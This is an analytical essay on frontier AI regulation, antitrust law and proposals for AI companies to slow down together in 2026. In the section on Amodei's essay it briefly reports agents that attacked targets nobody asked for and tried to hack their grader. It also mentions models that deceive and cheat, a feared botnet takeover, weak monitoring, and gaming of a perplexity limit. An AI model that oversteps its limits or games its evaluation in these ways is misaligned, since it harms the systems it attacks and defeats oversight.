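Nobody has measured how frontier AI laws affect competition, because even the oldest are too new. Research on other industries shows that the danger Stigler described is real. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by 15% soon after Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. They were more likely to keep the big suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained market share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) found that the law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's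 app store and halved the rate at which new ones appeared.

Drug approval rules seem to have had a longer-lasting effect. Since 1962, American companies have had to prove that a new drug works before they may sell it. The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas (1990) found that regulation badly damaged research productivity at the smallest drug firms but had little effect at the largest, which gained sales as their competitors weakened. The rules favoured large firms, but they also kept useless medicines off the market, so this doesn't show that they were a mistake.

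Neither case transfers directly to SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. The privacy law applied to firms of all sizes, with only minor exceptions, and drug companies of every size need approval for each new product. The two AI laws exempt most companies and let the rest release models without permission. But websites kept the largest suppliers partly, it seems, because those looked legally safest, and that finding may carry over. A bank or hospital might likewise prefer an AI company that has passed an audit, even if the law doesn't require one from its smaller rivals. Small developers could reduce this disadvantage by getting audits voluntarily, but they would then be paying a cost that the law exempts them from.

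The drug evidence applies more directly to proposals that require permission. The MONITOR Act would make companies wait for approval of advanced models, and a three-month wait is much harder on a company with a year's cash than on Google. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework that is not yet a bill, goes further. It would require AI companies worth at least $1 billion to get a charter from Congress, and smaller ones to get one from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years. Jayapal wants to break the power of the big technology companies, and the plan would force them to separate their AI systems from their data centres and chips. But it would also let officials refuse new competitors, a power the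 Civil Aeronautics Board used to keep new airlines out.

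## The 2026 call for companies to slow down together

Congress had passed none of these bills by September 2026, when Dario Amodei called on the leading AI companies to slow down together. He wanted the government to relax antitrust law, which normally stops rivals from agreeing to compete less. People who already suspected the safety movement of building a monopoly saw his proposal as an admission of it.

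### What Amodei proposed

In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

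Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he doesn't explain how he arrived at this forecast, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards for the test. The complaint about the forecast is fair. The missing safeguards may explain why the agents were willing to hack, but not why they chose their own targets.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. He writes that studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers have something to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies to keep training models but take enough time over safety, with outsiders checking that they do.

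In the plan's first step, evaluators from organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would work inside each frontier company. Anthropic promised to admit them whatever its rivals did. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would get desks, badges, company laptops and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could publish their conclusions, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings just because they made it look bad.

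Companies in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may progress without checks. Amodei considers regulation the best way to do this, because it covers companies that won't cooperate voluntarily. He wants a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations between rivals. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. These might include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compares to the SALT treaties that limited nuclear missiles.

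Amodei would let American companies slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026). That may not be very far. If American companies halved their speed while Chinese companies kept theirs, a six-month lead would disappear in a year and a three-month lead in six months. Chinese companies might slow down too if they depend on copying American models, but Amodei isn't counting on it. The controls he wants on chips and distillation are partly meant to protect the lead.

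### Who agreed, and to what

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks and would also give independent evaluators employee-level access. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right", as quoted in Constantin (2026), *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, agreed that a slower pace was needed. Altman's promise of access was the only specific promise any of the three made, and it did not commit OpenAI to slowing down.

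Altman disagreed with Amodei the next day. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes him as welcoming federal safety requirements but seeing no need to wait for them, or for an antitrust exemption, before starting work. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported independent auditors but said that a handful of entities must not control the technology.

The governments that would have to sign a global agreement were less interested. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. But later that month, the United States and China took steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

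### Why rivals may not agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 American law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The usual offence is fixing prices, but customers also lose if rivals agree not to improve their products. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay the introduction of equipment that would have reduced smog. They settled without admitting guilt.

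A concern for safety isn't a complete defence to an antitrust claim. A society of American engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price because it thought cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that competitors can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is unreasonable. Amodei's case for common limits on progress is uncomfortably close to the engineers' argument, since he believes commercial competition is making AI more dangerous.

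Much cooperation on safety is easier to defend legally than an agreement to slow down. Companies that warn each other about a new attack, or develop a test together, can still compete to build the best model. Promising each other not to train a better model before March is much riskier. Any company may decide on its own to wait until March, because the offence requires an agreement.

People who wanted AI companies to cooperate had anticipated this problem. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for frontier developers to stop when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, describes four versions of the idea. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with each other to pause, use a single auditor and all stop if any model failed, or be required by law to stop. The proposal names antitrust law as a particular obstacle. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI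 Safety Risks* (2025) cites OpenAI's charter, which promises that if a safety-conscious rival gets close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. By June 2026, Anthropic had also raised the possibility of a coordinated pause, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent it.

A waiver's effect would depend on who grants it. A promise from officials not to prosecute would still leave companies open to lawsuits from customers, who normally collect three times their losses if they win.

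| Way to reduce the legal risk | Who has to act | Effect on customers' lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance or a letter from antitrust officials | The officials | Customers can still sue |
| Registering joint safety research under a 1984 law | The companies | Customers can recover only their actual losses, but the law doesn't cover a promise to slow other research |
| A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | The president, who must find a threat to national defence | Companies that follow the agreement have a defence |
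| A new antitrust exemption | Congress | Depends on what Congress writes |
| A law that orders companies to slow down | Congress | Companies don't need an agreement with each other |

As Constantin describes it, Amodei's version would only require governments to permit the conversations, not take part in them. That is too lenient, because without a government official in the room, outsiders can't tell whether the companies talked about containing rogue agents or about when to release their next products. The Defense Production Act is stricter, because officials attend the meetings and keep a record.

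An American waiver also wouldn't protect the companies in Europe. The European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and its closest equivalent to a safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers only sustainability standards.

The US Chamber of Commerce questioned antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust*, published in November 2026. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough to let companies share tests and warnings. It would help much less with the common limits on progress that Amodei wants, which are the most likely to need an exemption.

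### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent other subscribers, and they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs allege that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. They are asking for triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged coordination.

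The complaint cites the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait as evidence of intent. This reasoning could discourage companies from even asking whether cooperation is legal. The complaint doesn't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law generally protects such lobbying, even by companies that want rules to hold back their rivals. The four companies are therefore allowed to campaign together for a law that slows everyone down, but not to agree among themselves to slow down. The distinction makes some sense because voters can remove a legislator who passes a bad law.

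To win, the plaintiffs will have to prove an actual agreement, not just similar opinions. Altman's clearest promise, to admit evaluators, doesn't limit how fast OpenAI improves its models. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, may have helped the plaintiffs more by confirming that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers will also need to show that they got a worse product, which will be hard because the companies kept releasing better ones during the autumn.

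The case was still at an early stage in November. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other companies and invoke arbitration, but the judge refused to allow the separation, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). That ruling doesn't settle whether anyone broke the law.

### Whether the result would be a cartel

David Sacks, the Trump adviser, objected that a waiver would create a cartel. The companies spend billions of dollars on training partly because each fears the others, and if they all waited, they could save some of that money and keep charging the same prices.

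But an agreement among the leaders would help newcomers rather than keep them out, for the same reason it would help China. A challenger a year behind that kept going at full speed while the leaders went at half speed would catch up in two years. Newcomers would be threatened if a government made the leaders' rules compulsory for everyone, and Amodei does want governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies. Il Foglio calls this a classic case of raising rivals' costs, in which a burden a company chose for itself becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on competitors.

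The size of the advantage depends on how much the evaluators cost. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has also hired Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator and will pay it $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, or about 6% of the development budget of the smallest company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. For the smallest company in the middle tier, it would be 60%. A law needn't require anything so expensive, but if regulators treated Anthropic's arrangement as the standard, few challengers could afford to meet it.

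The Manhattan Institute proposed giving the companies antitrust protection in exchange for open-weight releases. If the leading companies had to publish a model at regular intervals, startups could build on it, and an agreement to slow down would be less likely to shut them out. But the companies would be publishing models while telling the public that AI was advancing too fast to control. The trade makes more sense if they publish older models that have passed tests for biological and hacking risks. Those models would be worth less to competitors, so the government would get less in return for the protection.

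### Whether the leaders could slow down alone

Sacks also argued that if the leading companies think they are going too fast, they can slow down without anyone's permission. Legally, he is right. The usual reply is that a company that slows down alone loses customers, staff and investors to rivals who may be less careful, and the world gets dangerous AI almost as soon as it would have otherwise. This is a good argument against one company pausing for a long time, but a company with a lead can pause briefly without falling behind. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead before.

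In September, Infobae noted that Anthropic had promised to let others monitor it but had not promised to slow down on its own. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable model for a little over two weeks. After another of its research models got limited internet access, OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its strongest models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Anthropic then delayed the start of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident had prompted the delay.

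These decisions partly support Sacks, since each company slowed down on its own without a waiver. But OpenAI's two pauses together lasted less than a month, and six weeks is less than an eighth of the shorter delay that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. The pauses also covered only part of each company's work. Anthropic continued smaller research projects, and OpenAI released Astra 6.2 in November. Nobody has shown that a company can stop for a year while its rivals continue.

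### Whether METR is independent

Sacks doubted that METR was independent, and a slowdown checked by people on the companies' side would be worth little. The supposed connection, according to The American Conservative, is that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. METR says in its disclosures that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free computing credits and access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

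This is a reason to want other evaluators as well, but it isn't evidence that METR does what Anthropic wants, and METR's published work suggests it doesn't. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing material withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

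METR's lack of power is a bigger problem than its funding. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR is short of staff and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors matter because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

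Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of the money will eventually apply for a job there, and may not want to annoy a future employer. If the company pays the evaluators well, they already depend on it. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. The comparison fits Accenture better than METR, because Arthur Andersen earned large fees from Enron and Accenture has $1 billion to lose.

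A law could deal with most of this by giving evaluators access that the company can't withdraw and paying them from a fee the government collects. It could also bar them for a year or two from working for a company they have assessed. Without such rules, METR's best protection is probably its reputation, which it would lose if it covered up a serious problem.

### Rules that the companies don't write

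Karpf believes Amodei is sincere and agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry design its own supervision. He thinks each of Amodei's proposals sounds good in the abstract but benefits Anthropic, and that the company could revise any proposal that got in its way. He also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could be far more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. Doing so would not require a waiver or a new law.

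In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They accept that safety talks should take place and propose a way to structure them until Washington has better leadership. Like Karpf, they are hard to place in a debate between safety and competition, because they want the government to defend both.

Amodei's next essay went some way toward these critics. Democrats had just won control of Congress, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that he warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable and proposes five principles for a law:

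1. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before selling it, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. The government, or testers it had licensed, would test and audit the models, and officials could block any that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
4. A model that was much more capable than its predecessors would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before it could help to improve the next one.
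5. Officials could stop the training or use of a model that reached a given level of capability without matching safety and security.

The principles would bind companies at or near the frontier, so a small newcomer could grow for some time before they applied. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Amodei would let states set stricter rules in many areas, and that a company that obeyed the rules would still be liable for damage it caused through carelessness. The principles give the government much more power over Anthropic than the company's leaked draft bill did, which counts against the view that Anthropic only wants rules that suit it.

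The waiting period is the most original of the five. It would give other companies time to catch up, so a company with a short lead would find it harder to gain the runaway advantage that Davidson and colleagues feared. It would also give human researchers time to study each model.

However, the agency in charge could extend the wait. If it extended one company's wait from 90 days to 180 but not its rivals', that company would lose a three-month lead. The suspension of Fable 5 is a reason to doubt that officials would always use this power fairly. The law would need to make them publish their reasons for an extension and let a court review it quickly.

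Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the minimum it wants the law to impose. During that time it can still use the model for safety and security research. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than a hundred others. Supporters of a ban consider this inadequate. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," wrote Representative Greg Casar, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

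### A limit on how capable AI may be

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

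Such limits need a measure of capability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p₁, then p₂ for the one after it, and so on for N tokens, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N]

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. Lower is better, so the rule would forbid a company from going below a certain perplexity until it had met the conditions. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI also published how its models' perplexity had improved and asked others to do the same.

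Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company close to the limit could make its model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text without making it worse at hacking. Kaplan also thinks the rule would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's skills without improving its predictions. That would be unfortunate, since Amodei blames some of Anthropic's own incidents partly on faulty training environments.

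Perplexity is also a strange way to compare AI with people, because language models have guessed the next word better than humans for years, including when they were much worse at almost every job. Testing directly whether a model can hack a network or run a research project unaided would be slower and more expensive, but closer to what people are worried about.

OpenAI's proposal raises the antitrust problem more directly than Amodei's essay did, because rivals would be agreeing on how good their products may be. The companies would choose the limits and, unless outsiders checked, judge their own compliance. A newcomer that hadn't signed could overtake the companies that had. If a government adopted the limits and applied them to everyone, the antitrust problem would mostly disappear and safety would no longer depend on who had signed. A newcomer then wouldn't have to prove its safeguards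 were adequate until it reached a limit, but companies that had already passed the test would have an advantage, especially if they had helped write it.

Kaplan's figures also suggest a gap in the laws that Congress is considering. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. That is below the threshold in both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, so a newcomer that trained as efficiently as Anthropic could reach the frontier without either law applying to it.
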